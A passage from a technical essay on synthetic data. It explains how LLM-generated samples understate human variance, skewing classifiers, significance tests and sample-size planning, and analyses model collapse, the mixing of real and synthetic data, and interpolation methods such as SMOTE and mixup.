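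The decisions also go wrong if the groups differ in size. Suppose only a fifth of people belong to the second group. The best boundary for real people is then 65.6, because it takes strong evidence to put someone in the rarer group. In the generated sample, a small difference in score is strong evidence, so a classifier trained on it moves the boundary only to 51.7. It misclassifies 23% of real people, compared with 16% at the best boundary. This is worse than ignoring the scores and putting everybody in the larger group, which would be wrong only 20% of the time.

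### Effect sizes, standard errors and sample sizes

The same error affects statistical analyses. The gap between the groups, measured by Cohen's $d$, is 1.33 within-group standard deviations for the humans and 4 for the generated sample. With 100 people per group, the standard error of a group's mean, $\sigma/\sqrt n$, falls from 1.5 points to 0.5, so a 95% confidence interval narrows from about ±3 points to ±1.

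A narrow interval is especially misleading if the model's average is wrong. Gemini's average answers in Suchecki and Florès's study were typically off by 0.44 human standard deviations, which would be 6.6 points on this scale. Generating more respondents would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Using each persona several times can make the interval narrower still. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 30 times for each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents, which gave 60,360 synthetic respondents per method. Anyone who analysed these as 60,360 separate people would overstate the precision. If answers under the same persona have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ answers for each of $N$ personas are worth about

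$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. In Suchecki and Florès's repeated requests to GPT-5-mini, $\rho$ was about 0.84. With that value, the 60,360 answers would be worth about 2,400. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists both problems as common failures: treating dependent answers as independent, and inflated significance from low response variance. His remedies for the first include averaging the answers within each cluster and using multilevel models, which allow for the dependence.

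Pilot studies can pass the problem on to research with real people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. For a difference of 5 points, this is about 142 people when the standard deviation is 15. A researcher who took the standard deviation of 5 from a synthetic pilot would recruit only 16, nine times too few. The chance of detecting the difference would then be about 15% instead of 80%. Even a successful study would mislead, because with 16 people per group a difference has to exceed 10 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true one.

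In general, the planned sample is too small by a factor of $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the dispersion ratio within the groups. The silicon samples that Lam and colleagues generated had only about 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation, so a study planned from them would be 17 to 19 times too small.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests a safer way to use an LLM in planning a study. The researcher gives the model the expected scale and variance of the measurements and has it simulate datasets that fit or contradict the researcher's expectations. The researcher can then check whether the planned analysis works on both kinds. Because the variance comes from the researcher's knowledge of people, a narrow model doesn't determine the sample size.

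### Significant results where human studies found none

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published experiments in psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In these experiments, participants responded to one of several versions of a made-up scenario. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Where the original study reported no significant effect, the models' answers produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Papers on synthetic respondents sometimes cite this last range as the share of effects absent in humans that become significant in synthetic data. Özkan, for example, gives it for "human-null effects".

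An original experiment may have found no significant effect because it was too small to detect a real one. The figure therefore includes both real effects that the human studies missed and effects that exist only in the models' answers, and we can't determine from it how common each is.

Low variance alone cannot create significant results, because a significance test compares the difference between two averages with the spread in the same data. If a model's answers are independent and have the same underlying average in both versions of a scenario, about 5% of tests will be significant whether the standard deviation is 15 or 5. When the underlying averages differ, low variance makes the difference easier to detect. With a 3-point difference and 50 respondents per version, a test detects it about 17% of the time if the standard deviation is 15 and about 85% of the time if it is 5. The 3 points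 could be a real effect or just the model's reaction to a change in wording.

The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones when Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's $z$, a transformed correlation. For two groups of equal size, $z$ is the inverse hyperbolic sine of $d/2$, which is nearly proportional to $d$ when effects are small. Because $d$ is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, dispersion ratios between 0.33 and 0.5 could account for the whole inflation even if every difference between averages was correct. Five of the six models in Powdthavee's life-satisfaction study had ratios in that range.

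Li Ning, who led the study, says both parts of the fraction contribute. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, he says that human experiments are noisy, whereas repeated calls to one model produce larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them. The researchers also found identical answers across runs, so they adapted the materials and added constraints to simulate a more varied population.

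Noise probably explains only a small part of the inflation. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, about 39% of the variance between people was noise. Removing that noise would multiply $d$ by $1/\sqrt{0.612}$, or about 1.28, not by two or three.

Li suggests using models for trial experiments before involving people. But a model produced a significant result for 68% to 83% of the effects that human studies hadn't found, about as often as it reproduced the main effects they had found (73% to 81%). (The comparison is rough, because a replication normally also has to go in the right direction.) If a significant result is about equally likely either way, it doesn't help much in predicting which hypotheses a study with people would support. The direction of an effect may be more useful, since it matched the human result about 80% of the time.

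### Training on base-model, paraphrased and multi-source data

Training a model on generated text raises a more complicated version of the classifier problem, because the text can be narrow in many ways at once and variety is only one of the things that make examples useful.

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared base models with assistants as sources of training data. They showed each model three examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and had it write 1,000 new problems with solutions. They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on each generated set and tested it on 500 real problems.

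| Source of the training problems | Real problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 22.5% |
| The official human-written training set | 26.6% |
| Base Llama, then revised by instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Base Llama, then revised by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The base model generated more varied problems than its instruction-tuned version, even though it ran at a lower temperature. The average similarity between embeddings was 0.313 for the base model's problems and 0.421 for the tuned model's. The results differed by 4.7 percentage points, or about two dozen of the 500 test problems, so chance could account for some of the difference.

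GPT-4o's results suggest that variety isn't the only factor. Its problems were as similar to one another as the instruction-tuned Llama's, with an average similarity of 0.427, but they trained a model about as well as the base model's varied problems did. GPT-4o's solutions may have been better. The last two rows also suggest that other factors matter. There, an assistant revised the base model's problems one at a time, fixing errors and ambiguities but keeping the theme, and training on the revised problems worked better than training on either model's own output. A base model's output also isn't always more varied than an assistant's. On a programming task, it was less varied because the base model copied phrases from the examples.

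Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, generated datasets at seven levels of diversity to separate the effect of diversity from that of the choice of generator. For questions about long stories, they lowered the diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For completing short stories, they changed the number of topics the generator started from. They fine-tuned three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset of about 30,000 examples.

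As diversity rose, the models predicted real text better, but they always did worse than models trained on real data. The most varied short stories were also further from real ones than the least varied were, at a distance of 3.02 compared with 2.45 by the measure that Zhu, Lin and colleagues used. The generated questions stayed within 0.011 of real ones at every level of diversity. Starting from more topics made the stories differ more from one another, but not in the ways that real stories do. The role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her had the same problem, since its varied personality answers were almost never close to a real person's.

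Another way to get variety is to combine several generators. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had LLMs write alternative responses to questions that already had human-written ones. They fine-tuned two Llama models on responses from a wider or narrower range of sources, then measured the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's output under the original Llama, which is how unpredictable that model finds the text. A perplexity of 1 means that every token is certain, and a perplexity of 2 means that each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a coin toss. The table shows the results for source models of about the same size as the model being trained.

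| Source of the responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Another copy of the same Llama | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models, including that Llama | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on a single source made the output more predictable, while training on four made it less predictable. The models trained on four sources were also better at predicting new human-written responses, but moving from one source to four covered less than a tenth of the distance to the model trained on human responses. The experiment also doesn't show that the number of sources caused the difference, because the single source was always a Llama model, and Llama finds text from any other model less predictable than its own. A comparison with a single source from another model family would help settle this.

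### User simulators and the shortcut test

A training method can also appear to work on narrow data but make little progress on real data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the replies real people would write, for example to a Reddit post. The reward measured how closely each generated reply matched the recorded one in meaning. It climbed steadily on 10,000 synthetic replies but barely moved on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power.

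They attribute this to how predictable the replies are. Qwen3-8B assigned GPT-4o-mini's replies probabilities in the same narrow, high range as its own, whereas its probabilities for human replies were lower and much more widely spread. In their view, training on synthetic replies keeps a model within a range that all LLMs already share.

The reward may also be part of the problem, because it compares each reply with a single recorded one. In the two-group example, a model that learned to predict each group's mean would remove 80% of the squared error on the generated sample but only 31% on the human one. The flat curve on real replies may therefore mean that one person's reply is hard to predict, not that a model can't learn the range of replies people give. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case, and suggest that more varied prompts or a small amount of real data might make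 synthetic replies useful.

Some tests find no damage. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to strengthen a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes if the second sentence contains only words from the first. This is usually right, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge". Zhang and Pavlick generated examples with Llama 2 7B, further trained six versions of a classifier on them, and tested the results on ordinary examples and on the HANS dataset, where the shortcut fails.

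Only one of the six versions clearly showed the expected pattern of getting better on ordinary examples and worse on HANS. A second had a sizeable but inconsistent drop on HANS. Synthetic examples usually helped less on HANS than real ones, or did more harm, but Zhang and Pavlick found no consistent loss of robustness.

Their counts of the training examples suggest why. Sentence pairs that fit the shortcut were more than twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, but the shortcut gave the right answer for only slightly more of them, 91.7% compared with 89.9%. In the two-group example, narrow data misled the classifier by making the score look far more informative than it was. Here, the synthetic data made the shortcut look only slightly more reliable. When Zhang and Pavlick built a synthetic dataset in which the shortcut was always right, accuracy on the HANS examples designed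 to defeat it fell towards zero.

The generator may have helped too. It was a base model fine-tuned on the real training set, so it had not gone through the preference training that narrows an assistant's output. The result is weak evidence about data from a chatbot given only a few examples.

### Training on samples of samples

These experiments used generated data once. If developers repeat the process, errors can build up even when each generator is as good as its data allow. The simplest case is a normal curve. Fit it to real data, draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new curve to those samples alone, and continue. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, sets the new variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance falls each time:

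$$\operatorname{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2\mid\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma_t^2,\qquad \operatorname{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation and halves after 69 generations. A typical run loses half its variance sooner, after roughly 34 generations, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average across runs.

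Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the expected value of the variance but doesn't prevent the collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* reports that the variance still tends to zero in almost every run. Similarly, if a quantity is equally likely to rise or fall by half at each step, its expected value stays the same, but one rise and one fall together leave $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of it.

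The variance lost within each run reappears as variance between runs. In each generation the fitted mean takes a random step with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, exactly the amount by which the expected variance falls under maximum likelihood. If a thousand teams ran the process separately, the samples within each team would end up nearly identical, but the teams' means would vary as much as the original people did. Something similar happens with a language model. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a loop without any real data ends in a single outcome, and the probability that outcome $i$ survives equals its original share $p_i$. If opinion starts out divided 60%, 30% and 10%, every run ends with everyone holding the same opinion, and in about one run in ten it is the rarest one.

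Keeping the old data changes the result dramatically. Under what researchers call accumulation, each generation's samples join the real data and all earlier samples, and the next curve is a fit to the whole pool. The new samples make up a smaller and smaller share of this pool. If we count the fit to the real data as the first generation, the loss in generation $k$ is $1/(nk^2)$ instead of $1/n$, and these losses shrink fast enough to leave most of the variance in place:

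$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

| Samples per generation | Expected variance left after 100 generations, replacing the data | Expected variance left in the long run, accumulating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.8% |

Accumulation protects against sampling error, but not against a generator that is narrower than its own training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves that if a process keeps only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance tends to zero as a power of the number of generations, even with accumulation. A hospital that checked synthetic patient records against only its own patients could cause such a collapse, because it would discard realistic records of people it rarely treats.

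Post-training could do the same without any selection afterwards. Suppose each new generator's samples have the right mean but only $r$ times the standard deviation of the pool it learned from. Ignoring sampling error, adding the $k$th synthetic batch multiplies the pool's variance by

$$1-\frac{1-r^2}{k+1}$$

With $r=1/3$, as in the two-group example, the pool keeps 56% of the variance after one batch and 12% after ten. The real data are still in the pool after ten batches, but they make up only one eleventh of it.

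### How much real data to mix in

If real data keep arriving, a developer can keep their share of the training data constant instead of letting it shrink. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, worked out the best share for linear regression with more parameters than data points. One of their methods is called interpolation because the model fits every training label exactly, not because it makes new samples between existing ones. In each round, every input has a fresh real label and a synthetic label from the previous round's model. The new model learns from the weighted average of the two, with weight $w$ on the real label.

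Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance of a single label, and $c\sigma^2$ the noise variance that remains in the fitted labels in the long run. The real labels contribute $w^2\sigma^2$. The synthetic labels carry the previous model's noise as well as fresh noise of their own, so they contribute $(1-w)^2(1+c)\sigma^2$. Setting the sum equal to $c\sigma^2$ gives

$$c(w)=\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}$$

The other source of error in their formula does not depend on $w$, so the best weight is the one that minimises the noise factor $c$. That weight is $1/\varphi\approx0.618$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, and it gives a noise factor of 0.618 as well. The noise factor is 1 with only the fresh real labels, 0.67 with equal weights and 4.3 with a weight of 0.1 on the real labels. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, Garg and colleagues prove in several settings that the real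 labels should get at least half the weight.

Synthetic labels can improve on real ones here because the previous model retains some information about earlier real labels, which the procedure otherwise discards. A developer who could keep all the real labels and average them would do better still.

The golden ratio isn't a rule for building a silicon sample either, because Garg and colleagues assume that synthetic labels are as noisy as real ones and measure how well the model predicts averages. If the standard deviation of the synthetic noise were only a third of that of the real noise, the same calculation would give a best weight of about 0.28 on real labels. For predicting averages, narrower synthetic labels should get more weight, as long as they are right on average. A developer who chose the mixture by this kind of test would therefore use more synthetic data the less varied it was.

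Averaging two labels is also different from putting two datasets together. Averages of independent values vary less than the values themselves, a problem that interpolated training examples share. In a pool, every answer stays as it is. If a share $w$ of the pool is real, with mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and the rest is synthetic, with mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the variance of the pool is

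$$w\sigma_h^2+(1-w)\sigma_s^2+w(1-w)(\mu_h-\mu_s)^2$$

For the second group in the example, both means are 60, so the last term is zero.

| Share of real answers | SD of the pool | Dispersion ratio | Answers above 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 20% | 8.1 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 50% | 11.2 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 80% | 13.6 | 0.91 | 21% |
| 100% | 15.0 | 1 | 25% |

If half the pool were real, the classifier described at the start would be less overconfident. At a score of 55, it would give the second group a probability of 81% instead of 98%, but the correct figure is 61%. To reach a dispersion ratio of 0.95, the pool would have to be 89% real, so the synthetic answers would save little money.

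The last term of the formula can hide the loss of variance. Suppose the synthetic answers for the second group make up half of the pool and have a mean of 80 instead of 60. The error in the mean offsets the missing variance, so the pool's variance is $112.5+12.5+100=225$, the same as the human value, and the dispersion ratio is 1. But about 61% of the pool scores above 70, compared with 25% of real people.

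## Interpolation between data points

Unlike pooling, interpolation creates new answers by averaging existing ones. Machine-learning researchers used it long before LLMs, for reasons that had little to do with variance. The two classic methods are SMOTE and mixup.

### SMOTE and mixup

*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) is about making classifiers better at recognising rare cases. One of its datasets, from mammograms, had 10,923 examples of the common class and 260 of the rare one. A classifier that always chose the common class would be right about 98% of the time but miss every suspicious case. Copying the rare examples doesn't help much. A decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of thresholds, draws small boxes around the copies and still assigns new cases just outside those boxes to the common class.

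SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, places new examples between the old ones, which makes the boxes larger:

1. Take an example $x_i$ from the rare class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours in the same class, usually five.
3. Choose one of them, $x_j$, at random.
4. Draw a weight $\lambda$ evenly between 0 and 1 and create the example

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i)$$

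If one patient is 50 with a 10 mm tumour, a neighbour is 58 with a 14 mm tumour, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the new patient is 52 with an 11 mm tumour.

More than 34,000 works cite SMOTE, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), but the evidence for it has weakened. Papers that propose a new variant usually find that it beats the original, but independent studies find that the gains shrink once researchers use a strong classifier and tune its decision threshold. These studies also find that resampling damages calibration, the match between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients and a developer adds synthetic cases until half the patients in the training data have it. The classifier then starts from even odds instead of 1 to 49, so it gives a patient whose real risk is 10% a risk of about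 84%.

Mixup has a different purpose. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced it for images, to make classifiers more robust and better at handling new data, as Li, Lan and colleagues (2025) explain in *MDIT*. It pairs any two training examples, including examples from different classes, and averages their labels as well:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

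A picture that blends 70% of a cat picture with 30% of a dog picture gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The classifier learns to change its prediction gradually between the two classes.

The weight comes from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, which is symmetric about 1/2. With $\alpha=1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, as in SMOTE. A smaller $\alpha$ favours weights near 0 or 1, so most new examples closely resemble one of their parents. A larger $\alpha$ favours even blends.

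### How much variance averaging removes

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent points with the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$. For a given weight, their average has variance $(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2)\sigma^2$. Its mean doesn't depend on the weight, so we only need to average this expression over all the weights:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{new}})=\operatorname{E}\left[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right]\sigma^2=\left(1-2\operatorname{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]\right)\sigma^2$$

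For a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) weight, $\operatorname{E}[\lambda^2]=\frac{\alpha+1}{2(2\alpha+1)}$, and $(1-\lambda)^2$ has the same average by symmetry. So

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\sigma^2$$

| Weights | Variance left | SD left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha=0.2$, mostly near 0 or 1 | 86% | 93% |
| $\alpha=1$, uniform | 67% | 82% |
| $\alpha=8$, mostly near one half | 53% | 73% |
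| Always one half | 50% | 71% |

Blagus and Lusa (2013) derived the factor of 2/3 for SMOTE in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*. They point out that the mean stays correct but the variance is too low, so a $t$-test on the enlarged data overstates the significance of differences between classes. Silicon samples can mislead researchers in the same way.

In the two-group example, interpolating within the groups reduces the generated sample's within-group standard deviation from 5 to about 4.1, further below the human value of 15. The next table shows how the whole sample changes if uniform interpolation replaces the generated answers.

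| | SD of the whole sample | Scores between 45 and 55 | Scores above 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 18.0 | 21% | 14% |
| Generated sample | 11.2 | 16% | 1.1% |
| Pairs from the same group | 10.8 | 11% | 0.4% |
| Pairs from anywhere in the sample | 9.1 | 31% | 0.3% |
| One point from each group | 7.1 | 50% | 0.1% |

Pairing one point from each group puts too many points in the gap between the groups and reduces the standard deviation more than any other kind of pairing. High scores become rarer with every kind of pairing. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two values averaged, so interpolation never produces an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one already in the sample.

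Reweighting a narrow sample has a similar limit. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the human samples of 63 studies from a pool of LLM respondents. It reports that extreme answers were often missing from the pool, so reweighting alone couldn't reach the human variance. The next step was to edit the answers, changing as few as possible.

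SMOTE pairs neighbours, which are usually more alike than two random points. If the two points have a correlation of $\rho$, interpolating with uniform weights keeps $1-(1-\rho)/3$ of the variance, or about 97% for a correlation of 0.9. Blagus and Lusa found that neighbours are correlated when there are few variables, but that assuming independence works well when there are very many. The correlation does little to widen a narrow sample, though. Among a thousand generated answers to one question, the nearest neighbours are almost identical, so SMOTE would practically copy them and the standard deviation would stay at 5.

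### A version of SMOTE that keeps the variance

The formula also shows that the variance is preserved exactly when the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is zero. This product is positive for weights strictly between 0 and 1, so if no weight falls outside that range, every weight must be exactly 0 or 1, which only copies existing points. Any other solution requires extrapolation, with some weights below 0 or above 1.

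Gul, Azman and colleagues (2023) took this route in *Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, where they set out to correct SMOTE's loss of variance. They multiply the random weight by 3/2, so that it runs from 0 to 1.5. Its mean is then 0.75, and so is its mean square, which makes the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ zero. A third of the new points lie beyond the partner instead of between the two parents. (Intharah and colleagues count methods like this as part of the SMOTE family, so a method with "SMOTE" in its name doesn't necessarily interpolate.)

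Gul and colleagues tested interpolation on atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. They had recordings from 41 patients with the common type and only 5 with the rarer type, and generated new intervals between heartbeat signals for the rarer type. They also tried a smoothed bootstrap, which redraws real values and adds a little random noise. The table shows the results with four synthetic recordings for each real one.

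| | Variance compared with the real data | Recordings of the rarer type recognised | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMOTE | 26% lower | 41% | 75.2% |
| Modified SMOTE | 11% lower | 40% | 75.8% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 4% higher | 40% | 76.1% |

The formula predicts that SMOTE loses 33% of the variance and the modified version loses none, so the correction worked only in part. The smoothed bootstrap, which does not interpolate, came closest to the right variance. All three methods gave almost the same classifier, so a classifier's accuracy is not good evidence that a sample has the right variance.

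Even a perfect version of this correction would only preserve the variance of the points it starts from. Applied to the generated answers in the two-group example, it would keep the standard deviation at 5. Weights running from 0 to about 4.3 would stretch the sample to the human standard deviation of 15, but we would have to know that figure already to choose 4.3.

### Better classifiers from narrower data

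Mixup can improve a classifier while making its training data narrower. The overconfident classifier from the two-group example assigned a 98% probability, instead of 61%, to a score of 55 coming from the second group. If the developer applies mixup with uniform weights and the classifier learns the average label at each score, that probability falls to about 81%. The standard deviation of the training data also falls, from 11.2 to 9.1. The blended labels make the classifier less overconfident, but the new scores contain no information about how much people differ.

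The same distinction matters for a method that combines interpolation with an LLM. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification*, blame low diversity for the poor results of earlier attempts to generate rows of the rare class in a table. Those methods started every row with the same prompt, for example "Income is ≥200K", and got back rows that were much alike. Nguyen and colleagues made three changes:

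- Each prompt also states a randomly chosen value of another column, such as education.
- In the fine-tuning data, the class label always comes first, so that the model can use it when generating every other column.
- The model learns only from rare rows and interpolated rows, without any rows of the common class.

The interpolation averages the continuous numerical columns of randomly chosen pairs of real rare rows, which need not be neighbours. The interpolated rows leave out categories such as occupation. They give the LLM, a small version of GPT-2, more numerical values than a small set of real rows contains. The LLM then generates the synthetic rows.

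Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on ten tables by training a classifier on the enlarged data. They report the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when it finds more of the rare cases with fewer false alarms.

| Rows used to fine-tune the LLM | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Common and rare | 0.718 |
| Rare only | 0.786 |
| Rare and interpolated | 0.800 |

Leaving out the common rows helped far more than interpolation did. The gain from interpolation came almost entirely from two of the ten tables, and on two others the score fell. Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity by coverage, the share of real rows with a synthetic row close by. The full method's coverage was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the strongest competitor. But they don't compare coverage with and without interpolated rows or report the variance of the columns, so we can't tell whether interpolation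 made the rows more varied.

### Turning averaged embeddings back into text

Sentences can't be averaged directly, so to interpolate between two examples, researchers average their embeddings and have a language model turn the result into a new text. The last step is hard because most embedding models can't convert embeddings back into text.

*SMOTExT* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder from xRAG, a system that lets an LLM read a document from a single embedding instead of from its words. It embeds each text as a list of 4,096 numbers, takes a weighted average of two lists, and prompts the LLM to paraphrase the "document" that the average represents.

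The researchers tested the method on posts from online discussion groups, where a classifier had to identify the topic. Trained on 1,000 real posts, the classifier was right 83.6% of the time. Adding 2,600 interpolated posts raised this to 83.9%, and training on the interpolated posts alone gave 80.4%. The interpolated posts therefore preserved most of what distinguishes the topics. But the gain over real posts alone was tiny, and the researchers had chosen topics that are easy to tell apart.

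In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder for the purpose. First, they train a small adaptor that translates the embeddings of a classifier into a form that Llama 3 8B can read, using a large collection of ordinary text. Then they refine the classifier and the adaptor in turn on the task's own examples. Finally, they average pairs of embeddings and have Llama write out the sentences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on three tasks, with one real example per class or with the full training set. (Yahoo and AG News are about topics, and TREC is about what kind of answer a question calls for.)

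| | Yahoo, one | Yahoo, all | TREC, one | TREC, all | AG News, one | AG News, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real examples only | 47.7% | 69.1% | 36.8% | 96.0% | 70.1% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary mixup of embeddings | 51.6% | 67.9% | 37.7% | 95.7% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama asked to merge two sentences | 44.2% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 96.4% | 57.5% | 90.3% |
| inversedMixup | 54.9% | 70.3% | 41.6% | 96.5% | 77.7% | 89.7% |

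Interpolation helped most when there was very little real data. With the full training sets, the differences were about one percentage point or less. With one example per class, asking Llama to merge two sentences did worse than adding no sentences, so averaging the embeddings contributed something that prompting alone did not. Interpolation had a statistically significant advantage over ordinary mixup, which never produces readable text, in five of nine tests with few examples. Some of this advantage may come from Llama's own knowledge, because Llama also labelled the new sentences.

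Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) use interpolation to generate maths problems in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*. They noticed that a model answers more accurately in regions of the embedding space where it has seen many training examples. The correlation between density and accuracy was 0.81. Their method therefore looks for thinly populated regions:

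1. Embed the existing training problems with the model that needs improving, and compress the embeddings to two or three dimensions.
2. Lay a grid over them and find cells with few problems, for example fewer than 10 where most have 30 to 50.
3. Choose two problems from opposite sides of such a cell and average their embeddings.
4. Have the model write out the average as text.
5. Give this rough text and both original problems to a larger LLM, which writes a proper problem with a solution.

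For comparison, the larger LLM was given one randomly chosen problem and asked for a similar one. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that each of three models solved after training on 500 or 4,500 new examples.

| | Random, 500 | Sparse regions, 500 | Random, 4,500 | Sparse regions, 4,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 3 8B Code | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 82.4% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
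| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |

The new method was better in all of these comparisons, and in all but one on a harder set of problems. But unlike the baseline, it picks its examples from sparse regions, shows the larger LLM two examples instead of one, and adds the interpolated text. Without testing a version that has the first two changes but not the third, we can't attribute the gain to interpolation.

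I suspect the choice of region matters most, but the experiment can't confirm this. Evenly blending random pairs of problems would halve the variance. Jayaraman and colleagues instead chose pairs from sparsely populated regions, which put the new problems where there were few before.

Li, Lan and colleagues skip decoding and train an LLM directly on averaged embeddings of different tasks, such as a maths problem and a programming exercise. They present this as a way to increase diversity, but two of their choices work against it. They use $\alpha=8$, which produces mostly even blends, and then keep the examples nearest the cluster centres. Llama 2 7B trained this way averaged 30.5 on four benchmarks, compared with 29.5 for the best rival method and 30.4 without the selection step. These scores don't measure whether the training data became more varied.

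### Wrong labels and incoherent text

An average of two real examples can fall outside the region that real examples occupy, which researchers call a manifold, just as the midpoint between two houses on opposite shores of a lake is in the water. The average can also land in a part of the manifold that belongs to another class, a problem called manifold intrusion, and its blended label is then wrong.

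When two examples are averaged, the averaged label can be wrong for the result. This is easy to miss in text because nobody can read an averaged embedding, so Kong and colleagues decoded the averages back into text. They blended a question about a location, "What state did the Battle of Bighorn take place in?", with one about a thing, "What do you call a newborn kangaroo?" The result was a question about the name of a four-legged animal in North America. It combines elements of both originals, but it is a question about a thing, so the label "half location, half thing" is wrong. In another case, an even blend of "What is the Milky Way?" and "What year was Mercury discovered?" became "What is the name of this planet?" The answer to the first original question is a description and the answer to the second is a number, but the answer to the new question is a name.

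GPT-4o checked 100 of the decoded sentences and found fewer wrong labels when one parent had most of the weight. But uneven weights didn't always prevent them. A blend with 90% of a question about a state's motto and 10% of one about Elvis Presley's age at death decoded to a question about the US Air Force's motto, which belongs to neither parent's class. To correct the labels, Kong and colleagues had Llama assign a single new one to each sentence, which produced better classifiers than the blended labels did at every weight they tried.

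In a simulated survey, interpolation can produce opinions that few people hold. If half the population strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, averaging the two answers produces simulated respondents who don't care either way. Relabelling wouldn't help, because the answer itself is wrong. Averaging answers to several questions at once can also produce combinations that no real person would give.

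Interpolation can also produce incoherent text. Bystroński and colleagues warn that an averaged embedding may not correspond to any natural text, especially when its parents are very different, and that some of their outputs may contain inconsistencies or irrelevant details. The loss of variance helps explain why. Averaging reduces variance in every dimension of the embedding, so the averages lie closer to the centre than real texts do. This is hard to notice with a few dimensions, but in a simulation by Blagus and Lusa with 300 variables, the nearest neighbour of practically every new data point was an interpolated point, not a real one, because the interpolated points were all nearer the middle. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, although these are far from independent. The averages may therefore be very different from the embeddings of real texts on which a decoder is trained.

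A strong language model will usually write a fluent sentence even when details are missing. This makes the output more usable but errors harder to spot, and the model may fill in the missing details with its own typical phrases.

### When interpolation can help

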